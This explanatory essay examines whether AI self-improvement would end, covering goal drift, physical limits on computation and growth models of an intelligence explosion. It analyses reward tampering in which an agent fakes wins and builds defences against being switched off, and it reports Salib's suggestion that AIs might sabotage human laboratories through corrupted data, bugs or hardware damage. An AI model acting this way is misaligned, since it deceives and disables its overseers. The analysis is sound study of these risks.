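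Discounting explains the growth. Losing everything 66 steps from now is a loss of 10 at that point, but less than 0.01 when discounted to today. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 might therefore accept a rewrite that is certain to ruin its later performance. Errors in the agent's knowledge are less dangerous. If its utility function is slightly wrong but it optimises perfectly, the possible loss doesn't grow with time, because the agent never accepts a change that it judges to be worse. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that real agents may do much better. Still, an agent that makes small mistakes can't rely on its own judgement to stop at the right point.

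### Agents that seize their own reward

A realistic agent won't change its goal, but it may tamper with the evidence that the goal depends on. If the chess agent's goal is to receive a high reward signal, it can alter the chess program to report a win after every game. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't rule this out. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau modelled the possibility in 2011. This is usually called wireheading, after experiments in which rats with wires in their brains' pleasure centres pressed a button and ignored food.

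Omohundro's remedy is to define the goal by what happens in the world. A chess robot whose goal is to maximize the number in its win counter can change the number directly, but doing so gains nothing for a robot whose goal is to win games. The remedy requires designers to describe games and wins correctly in the goal, which a reward signal lets them avoid.

Even an agent with a perfect reward has a reason to improve, because it has to keep the reward coming. Suppose that tampering with the chess program gives the agent a reward of 1 per game, but also a 10 per cent chance after each game that someone notices and switches it off. With the same discounting as before, tampering is worth about 5.3, and honest play is worth 6. If the agent can cut the risk to 5 per cent, tampering is worth about 6.9. The agent therefore has a reason to become more capable before it tampers, and to keep improving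 its defences afterwards.

Hutter thinks AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, because dying early would leave it with little total reward. This is a good reason for AIXI to avoid tampering that would kill it, but not tampering that would leave it running.

### Goals that can be fully met

A system might also stop because it has achieved its goal. An agent that "satisfices" accepts any result that is good enough, so if its goal is to have at least ten paper clips, it can stop at ten. A maximiser always prefers a better result, so it can't stop there if its goal is to have as many as possible.

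Even with a limited goal, a maximiser can keep working indefinitely. Salib, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an AI whose only task is to clean the dust from one room. It might use large shares of the world's resources to recheck its work, because it can never completely rule out an error. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that some dust remains after the first cleaning, and each check removes 90 per cent of the remaining risk. The chance falls to 0.1 per cent, then 0.01 per cent, and so on, but never reaches zero. Each check raises the chance of success, but together they add less than 1 percentage point.

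The agent stops if checking has a downside. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by only 0.009. If the downside of each check is as bad as losing 0.05 points, the agent stops after two. It also stops if its goal is to be 99.9 per cent sure, which takes one check.

A good-enough standard doesn't rule out self-improvement, though. If building a powerful successor and cleaning the room by hand would both give 99.9 per cent confidence that the room is clean, a pure satisficer has no preference between them. It would need another reason to clean by hand, such as a penalty for using resources or a risk to its goals.

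### Disinclination and competition

Chalmers thought that if systems stopped improving, the most likely reason would be that they didn't want to continue. Hutter agrees, but doesn't think this is very likely to happen. His account of competition explains how improvement could continue even if most systems preferred to stop. In a society of artificial agents, those that want computing power will tend to acquire more of it than the rest. They will then spread while others die out, until most agents have this goal. Adding more computing power delays the struggle only briefly, because the agents soon use it up.

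Suppose 100 agents start with equal resources. Ninety-nine decline to improve themselves, while the other does so and increases its resources by 10 per cent each round. After 49 rounds it has more than all the others combined. If each round carries a 1 per cent risk of changing its goals, there is a 39 per cent chance they have changed by then. Such a change would be a loss judged by its original goals, but the agent stays ahead as long as its new goals still lead it to gather resources. Competition can therefore favour agents that risk their goals over agents that protect them.

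This kind of competition doesn't always favour intelligence. Hutter notes that bacteria survive and replicate very successfully without being very intelligent, so the winners might expand without becoming more capable. A decision to stop could last much longer in the worlds he describes where this competition would be weak or absent, such as one with a single agent, or one where a powerful government quickly removes anyone who breaks the rules.

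Salib thinks AI systems may be able to agree not to compete. Few systems would be able to improve themselves at first, and some might be exact copies that can predict one another. They might also be able to show each other their code, if they can understand it. He suggests the situation may resemble a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter prefers to help catch a stag if the others will help, but otherwise settles for a hare. An AI would then be willing to stop if it trusted the others to stop, whereas in an ordinary arms race it would gain by continuing whatever they did.

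Such an agreement would also have to cover the new systems people keep building. Salib suggests that the AIs might stop this work by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. The halt would then last only as long as the AIs could keep every human laboratory from making progress.

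## What physics allows

Even a system that never chooses to stop has to run on physical machines. Hutter describes two ways it could gain computing power. Inward growth gets more computing out of each kilogram until the matter becomes "computronium", the best possible computer per unit of matter. The system can also grow outward by turning more matter into computers, until no accessible matter is left. Hutter expects physics to prevent computing power from becoming infinite in a finite time. But he thinks a planet made of computronium would be a reasonable approximation to infinite computing power, because present computers are so far below the physical limits.

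### What each limit restricts

Under Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information at temperature T must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains that the basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it doesn't move to another part of the computer, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

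Computing doesn't always require erasing information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. The gate loses information and must therefore release heat. A NOT gate loses nothing, because its input can be worked out from its output. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done using only reversible steps, so in principle there is no minimum amount of energy a computation must use. In practice computers make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which releases heat.

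Quantum mechanics limits how fast a machine can compute. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E of time to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. A machine can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit earlier, though critics argued that he had misread the uncertainty principle. The Margolus-Levitin limit applies to every design. For example, dividing the energy equally among a thousand logic gates cuts each gate's maximum speed by a factor of a thousand, so the maximum total speed stays the same.

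Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits memory. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter in a sphere 10 centimetres across, the limit is about 10^42 bits. Packing in more energy raises the limit only until the region collapses into a black hole, which reaches the bound exactly.

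The speed of light limits how well the parts of a machine can work together. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, so a computer of that size would have to work as many separate systems, each making its own improvements. The speed of light also limits expansion. A civilisation that spreads in all directions at nearly that speed fills a volume that grows with the cube of time. If matter is spread evenly, doubling the time gives the civilisation at most eight times as much matter, and exponential growth would soon need more.

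### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied these limits to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass became usable energy, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. It could store about 2 × 10^31 bits, which is what a litre of light with that much energy can hold.

The laptop would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, at around a billion degrees. Each bit could flip roughly ten billion times while a signal crossed from one side to the other, so most of the work would have to be done in parallel. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. The laptop's entire mass, converted to energy, could supply that for less than a nanosecond.

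Squeezing the kilogram into a black hole would shorten the distance that signals travel, but the hole could store only about 4 × 10^16 bits and would evaporate in around 10^(−19) seconds. Physicists don't yet have the theory of quantum gravity they need to determine whether a black hole can compute at all.

A less extreme design would store one bit on each atomic nucleus and process the bits with ordinary electromagnetic forces. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of matter could then perform about 10^40 operations a second. This estimate is a more useful guide to what engineers might achieve, because experimental quantum computers already store single bits on single nuclei. But they store only a handful of bits, and a full-scale machine would need about 10^25. Reading even 10^23 bits one at a time, at a trillion a second, would take about 3,000 years. Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee anyone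 will ever reach the limits.

### How many doublings are left

Suppose that a large data centre in 2026 draws a gigawatt of power and runs a million AI chips, each performing 10^16 simple arithmetic operations a second. The total is 10^22 operations a second. Suppose also that its equipment weighs 10,000 tonnes. (These are round figures for the calculation, not measurements of a particular site.)

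Genewein and colleagues report that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, doubling every 1.7 years. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, doubling every six months. The table shows how long it would take to reach Lloyd's figures at each rate.

| Target | Operations a second | Doublings needed | Years at 1.5 times a year | Years at 4 times a year |
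|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg of ordinary matter | 10^40 | 60 | 102 | 30 |
| 10,000 tonnes of ordinary matter | 10^47 | 83 | 142 | 42 |
| 1 kg, all mass used as energy | 5.4 × 10^50 | 95 | 163 | 48 |
| 10,000 tonnes, all mass used as energy | 5.4 × 10^57 | 119 | 203 | 59 |

An arithmetic operation consists of many elementary logic steps. If each one counts as a thousand steps, every row needs about ten fewer doublings.

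The faster rate can't last for decades, because it depends on investment that multiplies by 2.5 every year. At that pace, spending of $100 billion a year would pass $900 trillion after ten years, several times what the world economy produces. The slower rate isn't safe to extrapolate either. Lloyd made a similar calculation for the computers of 2000 and got 250 years, but he thought it highly unlikely that the trend would continue for that long.

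Present chips erase bits constantly, so they would reach a limit much earlier, the one set by Landauer's principle. At room temperature, a gigawatt is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^29 erasures a second. If each arithmetic operation erases a thousand bits, the data centre already makes 10^25 erasures a second. Its computing speed could then double only about 15 more times at the same power, which would take 26 years at the slower rate. Going further would take more power, a colder place to release the heat, or reversible designs.

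All these limits apply to operations, not to what a system achieves with them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. A system might therefore become more capable even if its hardware could get no faster. But it couldn't keep improving this way forever, because a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs.

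### The whole observable universe

In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd calculated how much computation all the matter within view could have performed since the Big Bang. He took the speed limit set by that matter's energy and multiplied it by the age of the universe. The result is at most about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits, or on 10^120 bits if gravity can also store information. He generously estimated that all the computers built by then had performed about 10^31 operations.

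A set of 400 on-off switches has about 2.6 × 10^120 possible settings, so even 10^120 operations are too few to try them all. A problem that a computer could solve in principle by trying every possibility can therefore be far beyond any physical machine. AIXI's incomputability is a separate obstacle that would remain with unlimited hardware.

### Dyson's scheme for endless thought

Lloyd's second calculation covers only the past. In *Time without end* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether life and thought could continue forever in a universe that keeps expanding, and concluded that a finite store of energy might be enough.

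He assumed that thought depends on a system's structure, not its material, and that a suitably adapted copy of a living thing at a lower temperature would have the same experiences, only more slowly. At half the temperature, the copy would think half as fast and use half as much energy per thought, so it would need a quarter of the power. Life could therefore make its energy last longer by cooling along with the universe.

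Cooling alone isn't enough. The power that life uses falls with the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate falls with the cube, so below a certain temperature it would produce heat faster than it could release it. Dyson's solution was hibernation. Life would think for part of the time and keep radiating heat while it slept, sleeping longer as it grew colder.

In Dyson's example, the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. The total amount of experience, which Dyson calls subjective time, then grows as t^(1/4), while the remaining energy shrinks as t^(−1/8). By the time the universe is 256 times its present age, life has used half its energy and subjective time has quadrupled. Each further halving of the energy quadruples subjective time, so subjective time grows without bound and the energy never runs out.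 Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on the energy the Sun radiates in about eight hours.

Dyson also wanted memory to grow, because an immortal being with a finite memory would eventually have to erase all trace of its origins. The number of available atoms limits a digital memory, so he suggested an analogue one, which could store information in something like the angle between two stars. As the universe expanded, the being could measure the angle to more and more digits. The memory's capacity would increase by the same amount each time the universe doubled in age, so it would grow without limit, but very slowly. Dyson hoped that the physical world would turn out to be inexhaustible, as Gödel had shown mathematics to be.

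### Krauss and Starkman's objections

In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argue that Dyson's scheme would fail in any expanding universe. A hibernating society needs an alarm clock, which uses energy while it runs. Every clock also breaks eventually, with nobody awake to repair it. Backup clocks only delay this, since a finite amount of matter can make only a finite number of them. Getting rid of heat also becomes harder once the radiation's wavelength is much larger than the radiator. The radiator could grow with the universe, but Krauss and Starkman see difficulties there as well.

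Reversible computation needn't release heat, and *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which reviews the dispute, calls it "highly promising" for a civilisation that wants to last forever. But Krauss and Starkman argue that a system with a finite memory must erase old contents to make new observations or start new calculations, and erasing takes energy. A perfectly reliable reversible computer could go on rearranging the same information. They allow that this might be a kind of existence, "even nirvana", but they don't count it as life.

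Their most general argument is that a system drops to a lower energy state each time it releases heat, and no finite system has an infinite series of lower states. This is convincing if the system stays finite, but Dyson's memory depends on a system that keeps gaining new distinguishable states as the universe expands. So the disagreement is partly about whether the usable part of the universe can keep growing.

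These limits would not matter soon, because Krauss and Starkman expect energy to last for more than 10^50 years. They describe their limits as perhaps "of more philosophical than practical" interest.

### How accelerating expansion limits matter and memory

In the late 1990s, long after Dyson's lectures, astronomers found evidence that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy density of empty space that never changes. If so, distant galaxies will recede until no signal sent from here can reach them. Krauss and Starkman put the limit of our signals' reach at about 18 billion light years. They calculate that within a little over two trillion years, light from everything outside our local group of galaxy clusters will be stretched too far for anyone here to detect.

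Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), estimate how much energy a civilisation could still collect. They assume that its machines leave today at nearly the speed of light, turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Radiation sent from more than halfway to the horizon would never arrive, so the machines can usefully cover only an eighth of the volume within the horizon. The expansion of the universe also weakens the returning beams, and on average only an eighth of the energy sent from that volume arrives. The civilisation would therefore receive 1/64 of the energy of the matter now within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

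The horizon also produces faint radiation at about 3 × 10^(−30) degrees above absolute zero, and keeping a computer any colder takes energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit at this temperature takes at least 2.6 × 10^(−53) joules. Krauss and Starkman divide the available energy by this minimum and get a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the whole future. They get the same limit for the information that the collected energy could store. Reversible computing might allow more operations with this energy, but it wouldn't enlarge the memory.

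"Universal Limits on Computation" (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) concludes that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, can't continue for more than 600 years. With a doubling every 18 months, 600 years is 400 doublings, or a factor of about 10^120. Leaving distant matter in place and sending home only the results of computations would allow about a sixth as much processing as bringing the matter home, because each distant computer eventually loses contact.

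### Why a finite system must repeat itself

A finite memory also limits how long a closed system can keep doing something new. Suppose a closed system, which exchanges nothing with its surroundings, has N possible states, and each state determines the next. Within N steps, it must return to a state it has already been in, because there are only N. From then on, it repeats the same sequence of states forever.

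For example, a system that starts at 1 and repeatedly doubles its number, keeping only the last digit, produces 1, 2, 4, 8, 6, 2, 4, 8, 6 and so on. After the initial 1, it repeats a cycle of four digits. A system that starts at 2 and squares its number instead produces 2, 4, 6, 6, 6. It has reached a fixed point, because another step changes nothing. In the cycle, every step changes the digit, and each digit returns after four steps.

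A self-improving system in a cycle might discover a theorem, delete it to make room for another, and rediscover it much later. It can keep changing forever without its knowledge or program becoming final. But a closed system with N possible states can't improve at every step forever. If each state were better than the last by one consistent standard, the system could never return to an earlier state, so it would run out of new ones after at most N − 1 steps.

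The repetition could take a very long time. A memory of just 1,000 bits has about 10^301 states, and passing through them all at 5.4 × 10^50 a second would take around 10^243 years. Because a quantum state can vary continuously, a closed quantum system of this kind may never repeat exactly, but it returns arbitrarily close to its earlier states. In a system that isn't closed, chance or outside signals can prevent a regular cycle, but they can't increase the number of states available to a fixed, finite memory.

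### Which conclusions depend on cosmology

How the universe ends affects the limits on reachable matter and endless computation, but not the limits on speed, memory and erasure. Cosmologists have not settled whether dark energy, which drives the universe's accelerating expansion, is constant.

| Future of the universe | Consequence for computation |
|---|---|
| The energy density of empty space stays constant | Reachable matter and memory are finite, and the minimum temperature defeats Dyson's scheme |
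| The acceleration ends | The horizon can keep growing and the fixed minimum temperature disappears, but Krauss and Starkman's other objections remain |
| The acceleration itself increases | The limits are tighter, and it pays to compute early and close to the source of energy |
| The universe collapses | Dyson finds that an infinite amount of energy buys only a finite subjective time |

Lloyd also finds that a collapsing universe can perform only finitely many operations before it ends. The available energy rises towards the end, but too slowly to make up for the shrinking time left. Tipler's Omega Point, which involves infinitely many computations, needs an energy supply that grows without limit.

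Dyson assumed that protons never decay. If they do, all matter will eventually dissolve into radiation, and no computer made of matter can last forever in any of these universes. Krauss and Starkman mention moving information through a wormhole into a new "baby universe" as one possible escape, but consider this far more speculative than anything else they discuss.

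## What growth models predict

The laws of physics limit how far a self-improving system could go, but they don't determine how quickly it would get there or whether it would stop earlier. Growth models address these questions by relating the speed of progress to the level already reached. Many come from economics, where similar equations describe how research raises output.

### The growth equation

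The simplest model is

dA/dt = k × A^r,

where A is capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the general pace. The exponent r determines how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress. If r is above 1, the speed more than doubles, and if r is below 1, it less than doubles.

The table shows a system whose capability starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 per cent a year.

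| r | Type of growth | Capability after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than a straight line | 3.3 |
| 0 | Straight line | 6 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 12 |
| 1 | Exponential | 148 |
| 1.3 | Singular | Infinite after 33 years |
| 2 | Singular | Infinite after 10 years |

When r is 2, the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the one after that 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10 years. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to do this. Because the model reaches infinity at 10 years, it must have stopped fitting by then, though it may fit much of the rise before that.

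### Where the exponent comes from

Several recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers raises the speed of progress by only 74 per cent. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by 29 per cent.

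With a fixed human workforce, progress in this example is quadratic. It speeds up if AI systems do the research, because better software then supplies more researchers. Let A be the efficiency of the software, so that a stock of computing power C can run C × A artificial researchers. Putting this in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays constant, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is singular whenever λ is greater than β. In the example, r is 1.3. With the same diminishing returns that allowed only quadratic growth with human researchers, growth now reaches infinity in finite time.

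Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, because the number of artificial researchers grows but they don't become more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since they could also work on improving their own intelligence.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate whether better software would keep pace with harder problems. Their central quantity is the research return, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done doubles. (They also call this r, but it is not the exponent above. If there is no duplicated work, a research return of s gives an exponent of 2 − 1/s, so both have their threshold at 1.)

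In one illustration, an artificial researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next two need only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if this pattern continues, efficiency in the model reaches infinity after 8 months.

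Most of Eth and Davidson's evidence comes from the research group Epoch, which estimated research effort from the number of researchers in a field. Epoch's central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for four other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson raised these figures to allow for improvements that efficiency doesn't capture, and their best guess was roughly 1 to 4.

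They then cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power had been growing over the period. Some of the apparent progress in software may have come from larger experiments, which would no longer be possible with fixed hardware. But better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can be informative. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

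Later estimates do not settle whether the research return is above or below the threshold of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), put it at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They rely heavily on the same underlying estimates as Eth and Davidson, so their figure does not independently confirm the earlier ones. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models that also fall on both sides of 1, and describes the measures of research effort and results as very imperfect.

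The difference matters a lot once AI does all the research. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With a research return of 0.7, software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year, and then progress slows considerably. With a return of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If the return never fell, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months.

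### Why diminishing returns don't end growth

The growth equation never gives a speed of zero, however low r is. When r is −1, the system in the table takes about five million years to reach a capability of 1,000, but it eventually passes every finite level, so its growth is unbounded as well as open-ended. The equation can't produce McDermott's series, in which the gains keep halving and their total stays below a fixed amount.

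That is a property of the formula and not a discovery about AI. Ord notes that more flexible equations easily produce a ceiling. One way is to subtract a damping term from exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

If K is 1,000, the damping is negligible while A is near 1. It halves the growth rate when A reaches 500 and cuts it by 99 per cent at 990. Capability follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 1,000 without reaching it.

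The damping may occur because few possible improvements remain as the system approaches perfection. It may also occur because the system has become too large and complicated to improve easily, in which case growth could stall far below the best possible design. Eth and Davidson also expect a ceiling, because the research return must fall to zero at the physical limits of what fixed hardware can do. A constant exponent excludes this possibility by assumption, so a model that uses one can't be evidence against a final state.

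### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In the growth equation, anything faster than exponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this, too, depends on the formula. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A × ln A.

If A starts at 10, it passes 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three. This is faster than any exponential, but A never becomes infinite in a finite time. The time per doubling shrinks roughly like the terms of the harmonic series (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...), which have no finite sum, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time.

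An equation of this kind could describe a population of artificial researchers who learn from one another, if each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this kind of growth to singular growth because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord accepts that it occupies a narrow zone between exponential and singular growth, and that a little duplicated work could push a system out of that zone. The zone becomes much wider once a model allows for the time each round of improvement takes.

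### Generation time and Ord's theorem

Suppose that each round of improvement adds A² to a system's capability, A. Starting from 1, the system reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If capability instead grew continuously at a rate of A², it would become infinite after one unit of time. But if each round takes one unit, the system has only reached 2 by then, and it remains finite at every later time because it has completed only finitely many rounds, each adding a finite amount.

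Generation time is the time that one round takes. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink so quickly that all of them together add up to a finite total.
2. Capability eventually passes every finite level as the rounds continue.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date. If the second fails, even infinitely many rounds leave capability below some bound. If both hold, infinitely many rounds happen in a finite time, and capability passes every level.

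Capability can't reach infinity in finite time if the rounds of improvement shorten too slowly, however large the gain per round. Suppose two systems both start at a capability of 1. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n. The first never reaches infinity, while the second does so after about 101 years. Yet the first passes 2,000 in less than two years, and the second has reached only about 500 after a century. Whether a system reaches infinity in finite time is therefore a poor guide to which system would be more powerful at any date that matters.

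Eth and Davidson think that training times could approach zero. If software makes training 30 times as efficient, developers could use a factor of 3 to shorten the next training run and the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger system. If the first run took two months and each later one took a third as long as the one before, all the runs would fit into three months.

Ord considers a minimum generation time much more likely. Designing a new generation of chip-making machinery may take decades, improving the methods for the main stage of training takes months, and changing the software around a model can take seconds. But the fastest loops affect only a small part of the system, and they would probably run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same. Ord has the stronger case, because a single essential step with a minimum duration is enough to prevent singular growth.

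### Solomonoff's doublings

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff published a simple model of an intelligence explosion. In it, AI systems do all the research needed to make computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of their research, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the second takes 1, the third 1/2, and so on. These times add up to 4 years, at which point computer speed becomes infinite.

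If no doubling can take less than 3 months, the first four take 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4 years, which brings the system to year 3.75. After that it doubles four times a year, so its growth becomes exponential but remains unbounded. By year 10 it has doubled 29 times and is about 540 million times as fast as at the start.

Suppose there is also a ceiling at 20 doublings, about a million times the original speed. The system reaches it after 7.75 years and stops. Without the 3-month minimum generation time, it would have reached the same ceiling just before the end of year 4, and the last doubling would have taken two minutes. The minimum therefore changes how suddenly growth ends but not the final speed, which the ceiling sets.

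The model leaves out duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and Ord notes that faster chips have required more and more capital. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the model can reach infinite speed even if researchers don't double in speed each generation. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes 2 years, speed still becomes infinite after about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the generation times form a harmonic series, which has no finite sum, so speed never becomes infinite.

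### Ceilings and phases

Some of the ceilings that Ord lists are more permanent than others. The best possible silicon chip or neural network would be a ceiling only until someone found a better kind of hardware or algorithm. A lack of training data could hold back skills that people rarely put into words, but a system might collect more data. A shortage of resources could last much longer, because the Solar System has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars and expansion beyond it would be slow. Only the limits of intelligence itself would apply to every system in every circumstance.

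Growth can also have a speed limit without having a ceiling. If capability can rise by only a fixed amount each year, growth settles into a straight line. If it can rise by only a fixed percentage, growth settles into an exponential. Ord finds the second quite plausible, because it follows from a minimum generation time combined with a constant percentage gain per round. He describes a possible course in four phases:

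0. Human researchers drive exponential growth.
1. AI takes over more of the research and generation times fall, so growth is faster than exponential.
2. Generation times reach their minimum, and growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate.
3. Capability nears a ceiling and levels off.

Solomonoff's model with both limits accelerates until year 3.75, grows exponentially until year 7.75 and then stops, although a real system would probably slow down gradually. Someone who observed only the acceleration could mistake it for the approach to a singularity.

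### How far away the limits are

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how much further effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) could grow. AI could increase it by improving software, designing better chips or building more chips.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
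| Software | About 3 months to train a new system | About 50% | 10^12 (40 doublings) |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 65% | 10^6 (20 doublings) |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | 10^5 (17 doublings) |

Using all the Sun's energy would increase chip production by another factor of 10^9. The chances apply only if regulation, war and other human obstacles don't interfere.

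The software figure has two parts. Davidson and colleagues suppose that training the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 operations, while a human learns with about 10^24, so matching human efficiency would reduce the operations needed by a factor of 10^5. They guess that AI might then become 10^7 times more efficient than the human brain, but stress that this is very uncertain. They base the chip technology figure more closely on known physics, assuming that chips will approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase information.

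Many doublings can happen quickly. In Solomonoff's model with a 3-month minimum, 40 doublings take less than 13 years. Davidson and colleagues find it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day, and at that rate a system would exhaust the possible software improvements within six weeks. The effects on capability are also smaller than the numbers suggest. Going by recent experience, each thousandfold increase in effective compute brings an advance like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so 40 doublings, a factor of about 10^12, would bring roughly four such advances.

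The three loops could also produce a temporary plateau. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold before progress slows. Growth picks up again once AI can improve chips and build factories. During the slowdown, observers might reasonably think that self-improvement had ended.

### Conditions for runaway growth

Two recent papers state conditions under which improvement runs away. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, consider a capability I whose speed of growth is always at least a × I^p. If p is above 1, they show that capability becomes infinite no later than

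I₀^(1−p) / (a × (p − 1)),

where I₀ is its starting level. If I₀ is 1, a is 0.1 a year and p is 1.3, the limit is 33 years, as in the first table. If growth is never faster than a × I^p, with p at most 1 and a bounded, capability remains finite at every date.

Jafari and colleagues also derive limits on growth from limits on electricity, cooling, memory and data transfer, and argue that operators could use power caps to rule out a singularity. But ruling out a singularity is a weak guarantee of safety, since capability that doubled every day would not count as a singularity.

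Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, looks at whether one improvement leads to larger ones. His measure is

R = χ × a / σ.

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of this gain that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

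In this model, adding researchers or computing power speeds up progress without changing R. So fast progress is not evidence of runaway growth, and a system can pass the threshold for runaway growth before anyone notices progress accelerating. The length of the development cycle also limits how fast the effect of an improvement can multiply. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can at most double every six months, however much research there is.

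Runaway growth may also be temporary. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R starts at 0.75 and rises as AI takes over more of the development process. It peaks at about 1.06 when the system is a fifth of the way to the limit of its current approach. Then the growing difficulty of research outweighs AI's growing contribution, and R falls back to about 0.75 by the halfway point. A new architecture or scientific insight could move the limit and start another period of growth, so Burtsev warns against treating the limit as final.

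In Burtsev's scenarios, the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback, about 12 years with the moderate feedback just described, and less than six months with the strongest feedback. He chose the parameter values to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, and there are no direct measurements of a, χ or σ to show which scenario is closest to reality.

Several laboratories can also achieve runaway growth together when none could alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories produces 0.6 times as much further improvement there and 0.5 times as much at the other. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold of 1, but together they produce 1.1 times as much improvement in the next cycle.

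### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that claims of explosive growth need much stronger evidence than their defenders have given. In a model by Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad is right that a few suggestive considerations can't support a forecast like this. But the claim that improvement has no natural end doesn't depend on such fast growth. Intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take about 350 years to increase a thousandfold, without exploding or reaching a final state.

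He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, whoever is looking for them. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept up its pace of improvement only by investing far more labour and capital. This is good evidence against runaway growth with a human workforce, but weaker evidence if the researchers are AIs running on the chips. Computing power doubled every two years, growing about three-millionfold over the same period, so a workforce that grew in proportion would easily have made up for an 18-fold loss. The capital is harder to replace, because chip factories need materials and machinery as well as ideas.

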